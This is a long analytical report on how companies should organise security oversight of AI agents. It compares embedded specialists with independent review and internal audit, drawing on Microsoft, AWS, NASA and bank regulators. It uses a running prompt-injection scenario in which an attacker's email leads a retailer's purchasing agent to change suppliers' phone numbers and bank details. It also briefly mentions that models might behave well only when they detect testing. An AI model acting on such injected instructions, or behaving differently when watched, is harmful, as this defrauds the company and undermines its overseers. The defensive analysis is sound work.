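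The deputies were still in place in July 2026. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) credits them and a central risk register with driving accountability. On built-in controls, it reports that default settings now stop 83% of the company's software pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources, and that phishing-resistant login protects 99.97% of its user-device combinations.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three of the initiative's objectives have met their target, three are near completion and twelve have made significant progress. The previous report, in November 2025, listed 28 objectives. If that number has not changed, the other ten have made less progress or none. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* adds that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024, and treats this as a sign of whether they will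 follow controls or bypass them.

These results cover the whole initiative, so we cannot tell from them what the deputies contributed. Microsoft introduced new controls, pay rules, training and deputies over roughly the same period, and it does not compare products that had a deputy with similar products that had none. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reported in September that the company's leaders were seeing results from the overhaul, but those leaders were judging their own programme.

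### AWS's Security Guardians

AWS trains developers instead of placing a senior security officer beside them. Volunteers from product teams, called Security Guardians, encourage their colleagues to consider security from the start. AWS created the programme because every product needs a security review before launch, and product teams were growing faster than the staff reviewing their work.

At AWS, the product team stays accountable for its product's security. Its Guardian, a developer, helps with the threat model and the security tests, then does the first check of the team's submission for review. An engineer from the central application security team carries out the compulsory final review.

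AWS reported in 2023 that the programme had reduced medium- and high-severity findings in security reviews by 22.5% and shortened the reviews by about 26.9%. AWS attributes this to teams finding problems earlier, which is plausible because the Guardian checks the work before the reviewer does.

Other explanations are possible, however. Guardians are volunteers, and AWS suggests running pilots with, among others, teams that already prioritise security. Such teams might have had fewer problems anyway. AWS does not say how many reviews it compared or whether the products were similar. Findings could also have fallen because reviewers trusted a Guardian's work and looked less closely. Counting the flaws that emerged after launch would help rule this out.

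AWS still recommends the programme to customers and still describes its security teams as embedded in business units while reporting to the chief executive. But the measured results are three years old and predate the widespread use of AI agents. They provide modest evidence that trained volunteers make ordinary security reviews faster, and no direct evidence about prompt injection or agents' permissions.

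### The argument for embedding

The case for embedded management has three premises:

1. Design and daily operation set most of an AI system's security risk.
2. Only the people present can see and change those decisions in time.
3. Being present does not destroy their willingness to object.

If all three are true, the teams that build and run AI should handle its security. The first two are about who can do the work, and the third is about whether the company can trust the result.

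The first premise is convincing for a single agent. The purchasing team can't control when an attacker sends a false email, but it decides whether the agent that reads the email can change a bank account. The premise is weaker where risk builds up between teams. Microsoft found that the worst security failures usually come from several weaknesses that an attacker links together, such as a forgotten system and an account with too much access. Each team might regard its own weakness as minor. Similarly, no single team chose to make 20 of the retailer's agents depend on one supplier's model.

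The pace of software releases supports the second premise. In a product announcement, AWS cites figures that over 60% of organisations update their web applications at least weekly, while nearly 75% test them monthly or less often. A company that releases weekly and tests monthly deploys about three in four versions untested. AWS was advertising a faster testing service, but the gap is a real problem for any reviewer who visits only occasionally. The team also knows why the agent has each permission, which an outsider would have to work out.

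Still, "only" is too strong. A built-in limit can stop a payment faster than anyone in the team, and central staff can sometimes see more than the people present. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, account settings, network and live operation together, to find weaknesses that a review of one layer would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, though this does not measure how many weaknesses the system missed. People who are present can also miss problems. The purchasing team worked with its agent every day and still left it with two accounts and twice the board's spending limit.

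A more defensible premise is that the people working where AI is built and used can usually change a design earliest and at the lowest cost. That is enough to justify giving them much of the work of managing the risk.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Under deadline pressure, a person who sees a danger may keep quiet about it, or raise it and be overruled. AWS's announcement describes companies "knowingly shipping vulnerable code to meet deadlines", much like the start-up in Learmount's interviews whose teams bypassed checks. The people in these cases already had the knowledge, so moving more of it into the team would not have helped.

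Defenders of embedding can reply that the fault lies in the incentives. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, has argued in remarks quoted by The Stack that technical risk will not materially change without changes in incentives, ownership and tools. Microsoft's pay rules follow the same reasoning. This is a fair reply, but it implies that embedding alone is not enough. Changing incentives also works only if the reward for security can compete with the reward for launching, and Microsoft did not disclose in its 2024 announcement what share of leaders' pay depends on security.

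Loyalty to the team is harder to correct through pay. A specialist who has spent a year with the purchasing team will know how much the launch means to her colleagues and may come to share their view that the danger is remote. She also depends on their goodwill to hear about the next project. Russinovich told SecurityWeek that "if you alienate your stakeholders, you become ineffective". That is sensible advice on how to object, but a nervous specialist could take it as a reason not to object at all.

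The best reply is that an embedded specialist can object early, when objecting takes less courage and colleagues have less reason to resist. In the first design meeting, the specialist can suggest denying the agent access to bank details, and the team loses perhaps ten minutes. An outside reviewer who raises the same point the night before launch is asking the team to abandon weeks of work. The reply does not help when the danger appears late, for example when a supplier updates the model in launch week. A reporting line to the CISO gives the specialist some protection then. Moving specialists between teams every year or two would also weaken their loyalty to any one team, though some local knowledge would be lost.

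Unpaid "champion" roles combine both pressures. AWS estimates that a Guardian spends an average of 3.5 hours a month on the role, about 2% of a full-time job. One application security review takes about four hours, so either the average leaves out reviews or many Guardians do less than one a month. The rest of the time, the Guardian is a developer whose manager presumably cares about the product's launch date. The role is also voluntary, so a Guardian who becomes unpopular can give it up.

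AWS tries to make the role worth having by offering training, awarding coloured belts for achievement, and sending senior leaders a quarterly newsletter about what the Guardians in their organisations have done. It also gives Guardians figures on their impact to show their managers, which might help them get promoted. These rewards may keep people interested, but the number of reviews completed is a poor measure of willingness to object. By that measure, a Guardian who approves ten weak designs would look more productive than one who spends a month opposing a dangerous one. The company could instead record when a Guardian delayed or narrowed a release, and whether a manager overruled her.

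Neither company relies on the third premise in practice. AWS requires a separate review however good the Guardian is, and Microsoft keeps its red teams outside the product groups. The companies' published results do not test the premise either, because they cover findings, review times and controls but not how often embedded staff objected or had their objections upheld.

The argument therefore supports giving teams the daily work of securing their AI systems, along with the power to approve small changes and to stop an agent in an emergency, but not the power to approve large increases in their own agent's access. In the retailer's case, the purchasing team could decide by itself to let the agent edit phone numbers, but someone with no stake in the launch should decide whether the agent may edit bank details.

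## Separate oversight: independent challenge and internal audit

A team can safely approve small changes to its own AI agent only if it can tell which changes are small. Letting the retailer's purchasing agent edit suppliers' phone numbers, for example, could help an attacker redirect payments. A clerk confirms every new bank account by phoning the supplier on the number in the file that the agent edits. An attacker could email the agent a new phone number, request new bank details a month later, and answer the clerk's call himself. Editing phone numbers looks harmless on its own, so the purchasing team could easily miss this risk if it considered the agent's permissions for phone numbers and bank details separately. Someone outside the team who sees all the agent's permissions, and has no launch date to meet, is more likely to notice it.

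### The powers of a separate function

A company can call a unit "AI oversight" without giving it any way to change a decision. To be effective, a separate oversight function must be able to set minimum rules, see everything relevant, refuse or escalate a request, and report without permission from the team it oversees.

The function's rules apply to every team and add detail to the board's limits. At the retailer, one rule might require clerks to confirm new bank details using a phone number that no agent can edit. The function should also decide on exceptions, because teams that could waive the rules for themselves would not be bound by them.

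NASA, the US space agency, let exceptions pile up. In January 2003 insulating foam struck its space shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the agency had listed 4,222 hazards that could each destroy a shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about 77%, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. The report recommended an independent technical authority, outside the shuttle programme, to own the technical standards and have sole power to waive them.

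The oversight function needs access to permissions, logs, test results and past incidents without having to ask the team for each one. It also needs a list of all the company's AI systems. Banks have a similar need because they use many statistical models, for example to estimate loan losses. Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, two US bank regulators, each business line may keep its own list of models, but one party should keep a list for the whole bank. Otherwise nobody can see that several models depend on the same data or assumption and could fail together.

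When the oversight function refuses a request, the request is blocked until someone more senior overrules the refusal. The function can also escalate the request to that person, and the permission should stay off until she decides. A task force reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of three "keys" to every launch. The Columbia investigators thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop launch preparations. The bank regulators also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

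The oversight function should be able to send its findings to the board's risk committee without the project's manager editing them first. If the manager can remove a finding, the directors will read the manager's view of the risk as if it were an independent assessment.

### Challenge, audit and advice

A unit that uses these powers on individual decisions belongs to the second line. When the purchasing team asks to let its AI agent edit bank details, a second-line reviewer, who is still part of management, examines the request before launch and can refuse it.

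Internal audit, the third line, doesn't decide on the request. Months later, an auditor tests whether the limits hold and whether the reviewer did her job. The Federal Reserve and OCC set out the same separation for banks. Internal audit should check whether model validators did their work on time, whether the list of models is complete, and whether the validators have the right incentives to report problems. It should not repeat the validation itself. Auditors who validate models should not take part in the audit of the overall system.

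An advisory committee gives opinions, which managers may ignore. It cannot refuse a request or give assurance that a control works. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, the US Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans. In November 1996 the panel concluded that moving shuttle operations to a single main contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another team found that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel may have been right in 1996, since the effects took years to appear, but the programme also needed someone with the authority to intervene when they did.

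### Why separate the checker from the team?

People who gain from a release tend to underrate its risk, and a reviewer who reports to them is under pressure to do the same. A company therefore needs a reviewer who does not report to them, as long as an outsider can know enough to judge the risk.

The first of these claims can be true even when everyone is honest. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that people seldom challenge a model when its results favour them. People may also think a model is low-risk because decisions based on it have turned out well so far. Shuttle managers made a similar mistake when they came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, because foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. When engineers asked for images of Columbia in orbit to assess the damage, managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger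 without the images that might have shown it. The investigators thought managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

The purchasing team could fall into the same habit after its agent has read 10,000 emails without incident. That record is good evidence of how the agent handles ordinary emails, but if nobody has yet tried an attack, it is little guide to how the agent would handle one.

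An outside reviewer, such as a CISO who isn't responsible for keeping shelves stocked, may overrate the risk. This is a reason to let the team appeal her refusals, but not to let it approve its own requests.

NASA also provides the clearest evidence that checkers come under pressure when they depend on the programmes they check. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office, but safety staff at its centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that programmes still "bought" safety services and so supported the livelihoods of their own checkers. One manager held overlapping roles for the shuttle programme, a NASA centre and headquarters,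 and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the important meetings but were largely silent.

This is only one organisation, and money was not the only reason for the silence. Safety staff also could not do their own detailed analysis, so the people they faced almost always had more information than they did. A company that pays its reviewers from a central budget but denies them logs and testing tools would fix only part of this problem.

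A separate reporting line also doesn't prove that the checking is effective. The bank regulators wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and recommended judging it by results, such as a record of models that changed because of a validator's findings. The retailer's directors could ask how many requests the second line refused or narrowed last year. If there were none, the teams might have been unusually careful or the reviewers might have been timid, so the directors should read a few approved requests.

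### Can an outsider know enough?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found several examples of independent oversight. In the US Navy, an independent division sets the limits within which the fleet operates its nuclear reactors, and the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre with about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, checks Air Force rockets from design to launch. The Board credited this work with helping to reduce the launch failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

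These checkers worked outside the programmes, but they were experts in the subject. In AI security, it is harder to find reviewers who are both independent and expert. A supplier can change a language model overnight, so a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date much faster than an engineer's knowledge of a submarine. There also seem to be few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit (Schuett, 2024, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*).

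However, a reviewer can often find a serious flaw without being able to build the system. Engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects they had designed Crater to handle, and they noted a gap of this kind at the bottom of their slide. Neither the programme's managers nor its safety staff pursued it. Even without understanding Crater's equations, a reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tested it on something this big. She could ask the purchasing team similar questions, such as whether its test emails resembled real emails from suppliers, and which version of the model it tested.

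She can also insist on controls that don't depend on the model. If the permission system stops the agent from changing bank details, the block will still hold after the supplier next updates the model, and an ordinary IT auditor can test it. An outsider can therefore know enough to judge what an agent may access. Judging how a model will respond to a new kind of attack takes much more expertise, and even specialists may be wrong. A company that lacks such specialists should avoid uses whose safety depends on that judgement.

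As another way to use scarce experts, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested letting a model's developers do some of the validation, since they know it best. An independent party must still examine their work critically and run additional tests. At the retailer, the purchasing team could run most of the 150 attacks on its agent, and the reviewer could add 20 of her own that the team has not seen.

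### What happened to the two precedents

SR 11-7, the 2011 bank guidance, summed up its aim as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They need incentives to challenge the model, the competence to do it well, and enough influence to make managers act.

The guidance dealt with wrong or misused results rather than attacks, so it has always applied to AI security only by analogy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other bank regulators issued the same text. The new guidance retains effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and influence. But it puts less weight on where reviewers sit in the organisation, and states that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure.

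The 2026 text is also weaker as a model for governing AI agents. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that gives an AI agent access to payments has to work out its own controls. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

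The new guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", if it takes extra precautions. In 2011 the regulators had mentioned a lack of data and other limitations as reasons. If a company applies this exception to AI agents, someone outside the team that wants to launch should decide whether the need is urgent, because the team itself will usually think it is. That person should also set a date by which the agent must pass validation or stop running.

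NASA accepted the recommendation for an independent technical authority, but Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that fully implementing it had been the biggest challenge for the official in charge. The article also reported progress, as even the least influential employee was now "no more than two complaints away" from him. NASA later settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes them as named individuals at several levels who oversee programmes independently.

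In February 2017, 14 years after the accident, a NASA team began to review whether this arrangement met the investigators' intent, according to the minutes of a meeting at NASA (2018). This history is good evidence that dependent oversight can fail, but it doesn't show how much safer independent oversight made NASA.

### Should AI have its own oversight function?

Many companies oversee AI by adding it to the work of their privacy, security and compliance teams. In *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola argue that this will not work at scale, because AI raises problems that separate departments cannot manage well. They recommend that a company create a central AI governance function with its own staff once it uses enough AI. Sethaphanich is a senior lawyer for AI governance at McDonald's. SchianodiCola is an adviser at Credo AI, an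 AI governance vendor that would benefit if more companies took this advice.

The argument has some force. The privacy team might check what personal data each of the retailer's agents can read, and the security team might check each agent's login, without either team noticing that 20 agents depend on the same supplier's model. A central function could review all the agents together and notice that shared dependence.

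One objection is that the new function will duplicate existing ones. The purchasing team might have to describe its agent on four forms, for privacy, security, compliance and AI governance, and each department might assume that another had tested the payment limit. Similarly, Schuett writes that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups send them uncoordinated reports, which may still leave gaps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also warned that extra layers of protection add complexity, which can itself cause failures. A new function would also compete with the CISO for the few people who understand AI security.

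This reply is stronger for AI security than for AI governance in general. A company may have nobody responsible for whether its AI treats job applicants fairly, but it already has people who control logins, test software and respond to attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise using those existing arrangements for AI. The company may lack someone who can challenge the decisions of the CISO's staff, and it could give that job to its risk function.

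A sensible first step is therefore to find out which necessary powers no existing unit has, and assign them. A dedicated function becomes worthwhile when the existing units can't keep up, for example if requests wait so long that teams start to hide their agents. Even then, the company should remove an old form when it adds a new one.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

A second-line function can challenge individual decisions, but the board still needs to know whether that function works. Schuett argues that frontier AI developers need internal audit for this reason. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and those executives may tell them only what they want to hear. A chief audit executive can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the size of a risk.

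Schuett's auditors would first examine the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, which can mislead. The developer may not test for some capabilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often helped build the model and want to release it. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only because it can tell it is being tested.

Auditors could hire an outside team to attack the developer's systems, and could check whether staff follow recognised standards for secure software. They could also check whether the developer keeps its promises to pause work when its safeguards are inadequate. Because a pause would be very expensive, the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

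Internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers, though Schuett acknowledges that this is not one of its usual jobs. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is dangerous, and the head of research threatens to fire him if he says so. Auditors are independent of that manager but still inside the company, so he could tell them without making sensitive details public.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, because researchers have to answer questions and a serious finding can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months. He replies that rushing can also be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This shows how expensive a bad launch can be, but an audit of risk management might not have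 caught those mistakes.

Senior managers can also capture internal audit through informal influence, even when it reports to the board. Schuett recommends adding outside auditors and independent attack teams to counter this. Finally, internal audit depends on the ability and courage of the auditors. Since few people know both AI and auditing, he recommends teaching AI to some auditors and auditing to some AI governance specialists.

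Schuett also cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, including a study in which internal IT audits improved information security. No frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote, so his case for introducing one rests on reasoning and the experience of other industries.

### What to audit, and how often

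Schuett left open how a developer would run such a function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options, partly to help companies meet the assurance duties in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. It distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance.

| Level of audit | What the auditor might ask | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction |
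|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safety tests reflect how the model really behaves? Do filters block harmful output under attack? | Fast | High | High |
| System | Are the model's weights secure? Would staff detect and contain an attack? | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Do the board's decisions match the real technical risk? | Slowly | High | Medium |

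Model audits need scarce specialists and can delay a release, and new attack methods soon make their results obsolete. System audits can use IT auditors' existing skills and standards, and they cover logging and access controls, which change more slowly than models. Governance audits rely mostly on documents and interviews.

Each level of audit misses something important. A model audit does not show whether a thief could copy the weights. A system audit can show whether the company would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed. A company may pass a governance audit with good paperwork that nobody follows. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known weaknesses that attackers then exploited.

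Gomez and colleagues judged the ratings using auditing standards and earlier research, and no developer has tested them. Still, they are plausible, and also useful to a company that only rents its AI. The retailer's auditor can't inspect the supplier's model, and any finding about how well it resists attacks may no longer hold after the next update. She will usually get more lasting value from testing whether the agent can change a bank account and checking who approved its permissions.

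Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for frontier AI, where Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about 16 weeks. Their sample plan allows 100 days of work to audit one set of tests for dangerous cyber capabilities. A team of four working five days a week could finish in five weeks, but a single auditor would need 20, by which time the developer might have released another model.

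Threats can also change between audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyber attacks in which people used its AI but still closely directed the operations. In November it described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An annual audit plan written that summer would have given too little attention to attacks carried out mostly by AI.

Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for fast-changing areas or after a serious incident. They do not recommend auditing everything more often, because this would take safety staff away from their main work. A rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty than a full audit. Software can check some controls continuously, such as who has access to what, but it is expensive to set up and someone has to audit the software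 too.

Revising the audit plan every quarter is the least demanding improvement, since it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. The retailer's chief audit executive could then give the purchasing agent higher priority in the month it gains access to the supplier file.

### Who should audit, and what they may see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues rate the drawbacks of each arrangement for a frontier developer.

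| Arrangement | Risk to independence or credibility | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to secrets | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Shared: in-house lead with outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company well and work within its security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies. But it needs access to more secrets than a developer may safely share, and it may go easy on a client that also buys its consulting services.

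The shared arrangement looks best in the table partly because the table omits its main weakness, which Gomez and colleagues describe in their text. It is harder to coordinate, and people may be unsure who owns a finding or has to follow it up. They still favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

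Giving auditors access is the hardest problem for a developer. Under auditing standards, auditors should be able to see everything they need, but every auditor who can open a model's weights has a login that an attacker could steal. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and governance documents on the company's ordinary systems. Only technical evaluators would see weights, detailed attack results and evidence from security incidents, and only in a "clean room".

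This is a closed computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. It disables copying and screen capture, and records everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, the evaluator would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

A company can also limit how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

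Some audits need less access. METR, another independent research organisation, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. METR worked from documents, without testing the model, so its conclusions covered only the method.

Auditors who lack the evidence for "reasonable assurance" should tell directors that they can give only "limited assurance". Boeing had written procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits of the work found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Similarly, an auditor who reads the retailer's policies can confirm only that it has a rule about bank details. To find out whether the rule works, she needs a test copy of the purchasing agent, a file of invented suppliers, and permission to send the agent a fraudulent email.

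## Embedded or separate: the evidence and the combined designs

Much of the research on how organisation affects security compares central with local decisions, which is a different choice from embedded or separate. Embedded or separate concerns where people do the security work and whether they depend on the team they check. Central or local concerns who makes the decision, which could be one office for the whole company or each department for itself. A company can therefore place security specialists in its teams and still decide centrally. Suppose the purchasing team wants its agent to edit suppliers' bank details. The retailer could handle the request in four ways:

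| | Department decides | Central office decides |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist works in the team | She advises, and the head of purchasing approves the access | She examines the request with the team, and the CISO approves or refuses it |
| Specialist works outside the team | She sends an opinion, which the head of purchasing may ignore | She examines the request from outside, and the CISO approves or refuses it |

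AWS, with its Security Guardians and central reviews, comes close to the top right-hand option.

A decision can be made centrally without being independent. If the CIO installs the company's AI systems and also decides how secure they must be, the CIO is judging their own work.

### Breaches at universities

Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 US universities and colleges over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches. The link was stronger at public universities, those that did more research and those with a wide mix of systems.

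According to Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), the researchers explain that a single department can seldom afford a security specialist but a central office can. Once the office finds a weakness, it can also warn every department. An earlier version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), found that universities that outsourced their security were also less likely to suffer a breach, after correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource. An outside contractor is further from the teams than any central office, so this result suggests that specialist skill may matter more than closeness.

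The study did not assign universities to central or local decision-making, so good management might explain both why a university centralised and why its systems were in good order. The study also measured decisions about IT in general, and security decisions may follow a different pattern. Kronhjem's *An empirical study of the impact of the IT organization*, a thesis based on 53 questionnaires from Denmark, found such a difference in its results on the maturity of companies' cyber risk management, where the pattern of central and local control for cyber security was the reverse of the pattern for IT.

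The central offices may not have been independent either. According to EdTech Magazine's *When CISOs Are Independent of CIOs, Higher Ed Institutions Benefit* (2019), only about 18% of CISOs in higher education reported to someone other than the CIO. The university study is therefore reasonable evidence for central decisions, but not for separate oversight.

### Auditors and security teams

Research on internal audit comes closer to the question of independence. Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of a good relationship*, compared the quality of the relationship between internal auditors and security staff with counts of security problems. Where the relationship was better, organisations reported more control weaknesses and more breaches of their own rules. They also detected more security incidents, both before and after serious harm had occurred. Relationships were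 better where the CISO did not report to the IT department and where management gave security more support.

The study counted only the incidents that organisations detected, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse. It also can't show whether total harm fell, because organisations detected more incidents after the damage was done as well. People who trust each other probably find problems that would otherwise stay hidden, so a board that improves cooperation between its auditors and its CISO should expect recorded incidents to rise at first. Cutting bonuses in response would discourage both groups from looking for problems.

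*Internal Audit's Contribution to the Effectiveness of Information Security (Part 1)* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, used interviews with auditors and security staff at four organisations, followed by a survey of security professionals. One manager described "a game of cat and mouse", in which auditors tried to catch the IT department and the IT department hid things from them. In the survey, relationships were better where auditors knew more about security and reviewed it more often. Whether staff saw the auditors as police or as advisers made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that a company's independent auditors can earn cooperation through competence without becoming lenient.

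Audit leaders who meet the security team more often also report better relations with it. In a survey for The IIA's *Natural Allies*, a report produced with AuditBoard, 95% of audit leaders who met the security team at least every two weeks called the relationship effective, compared with 15% of those who never met it. The survey measured opinions, and people who already get on may meet more often.

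One audit leader in the report told a board about numerous security findings, and the next day the CISO told the same board that all was well. The two now show each other their presentations beforehand. This is a sensible way to correct facts, but if they use it to agree on a single message, the board loses its best chance of learning that its experts disagree.

### Security and IT executives in top management

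Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, used data from 2003 to 2008 and found that breaches were less likely at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. An early version, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status* (Kwon, Rees and Wang), reports a coefficient of −0.366, which means the odds of a breach were about 31% lower at these companies. If a company without such an executive had a 10% chance of a breach, a similar company with one would have a chance of about 7%.

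The estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.215, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% lower odds to 6% higher odds, so there may have been no difference. The published figures may also differ from the early ones.

Other studies suggest that the IT knowledge of chief executives and boards matters. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, associates chief executives' IT expertise with fewer breaches. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. They found that a chief executive with IT experience and a board with ties to technology companies each reduced the likelihood of a breach, and did so more in larger companies. Each had a stronger effect when the company had both.

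ISTARI's *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches* summarises a study with a contrary result, in which companies that publicly named a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. Companies with more data to steal probably have more reason to appoint a CIO, which is a likelier explanation than that naming one attracts many hackers. Similar differences between companies could also distort the favourable results, so both kinds of finding are hard to interpret.

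These studies all cover chief executives, boards or IT executives. Gao, Wattal and Thatcher (2025), in *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, studied CISOs at companies in the S&P 1500 share index, but the outcome they measured was innovation. Companies with a CISO in top management innovated more, partly because they reduced security risks that would have held projects back. This is some evidence against the worry that a powerful CISO only slows a company down, but it does not show how many attacks such a CISO prevents.

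### What carries over to AI

Most of this research uses data from before companies gave language models access to their accounts, so its value for AI depends on whether the same causes apply. The shortage of specialists is, if anything, worse in AI security. Sharing warnings is also more useful, because one attack may work on all 20 of the retailer's agents. Both are reasons to have one central group set the rules and employ the experts.

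The case for deciding everything centrally is weaker because an agent's tools, permissions and model may change every few weeks, whereas a university can choose an email system and keep it for years. The people who use the agent also know best what each permission is for. None of the studies compares embedded specialists with separate ones, so the choice between them still rests mainly on the arguments about local knowledge and independence.

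### What the AI surveys measure

Four recent surveys deal with AI directly: the IANS and Artico Search survey of CISOs, the survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), IBM's annual study of breach costs (2026), and a survey by the cyber security company Heimdal (2026).

| Survey | Sponsor | Who took part | What it measures |
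|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | IANS and Artico Search | 113 CISOs | Opinions about risk, and which controls companies report having |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Google, which also helped write the questions | 300 IT and security professionals | Reported use of AI, policies and confidence |
| IBM | IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Incidents and their estimated cost, with self-reported controls |
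| Heimdal | Heimdal | 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and US | Mainly opinions |

None of the four studies could show that a way of organising AI security causes fewer losses. Each compares different respondents at one time, and their designs do not separate the effect of an arrangement from the effects of other differences between the companies.

The IANS survey has the most striking result, with Lagonsin reporting that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for those with immature ones. IANS titled its summary of the findings *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026). But the CISOs rated their own risk, and pride in a programme may lead a CISO both to call it mature and to rate its risks low. IANS's research director put it more carefully, saying that organisations with stronger programmes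 "rate their risk far lower".

Many CISOs have a weak basis for those ratings because their organisations have done little testing. In the same survey, 66% of organisations had a policy specifically for AI, but 71% had never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% did not consider such tests a priority. Only 19% had defences against prompt injection. A majority, 60%, kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically checked it.

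Heimdal's results make low scores seem even less reassuring. In a paid press release carried by TechRound (2026), Heimdal reports that 56% of UK teams with full visibility of their company's AI use named data leaks as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. If people worry more when they can see more, a company might raise its perceived risk by improving its monitoring. Perceived risk could then fall either because controls have improved or because monitoring has lapsed, and a board cannot tell which from the score.

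In the survey's headline result, 29% of top executives and vice-presidents in the US said that their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. The UK figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal describes this as a divide "inside the same organisations", but does not say that it compared executives with staff from their own companies. The executives may have worked for better-protected companies, or known about insurance and contracts that the mid-level staff did not. Good news may also reach executives more easily than bad. A board can easily test this by asking the CISO, the head of purchasing and the engineer who maintains the agent the same question, and then asking why their answers differ.

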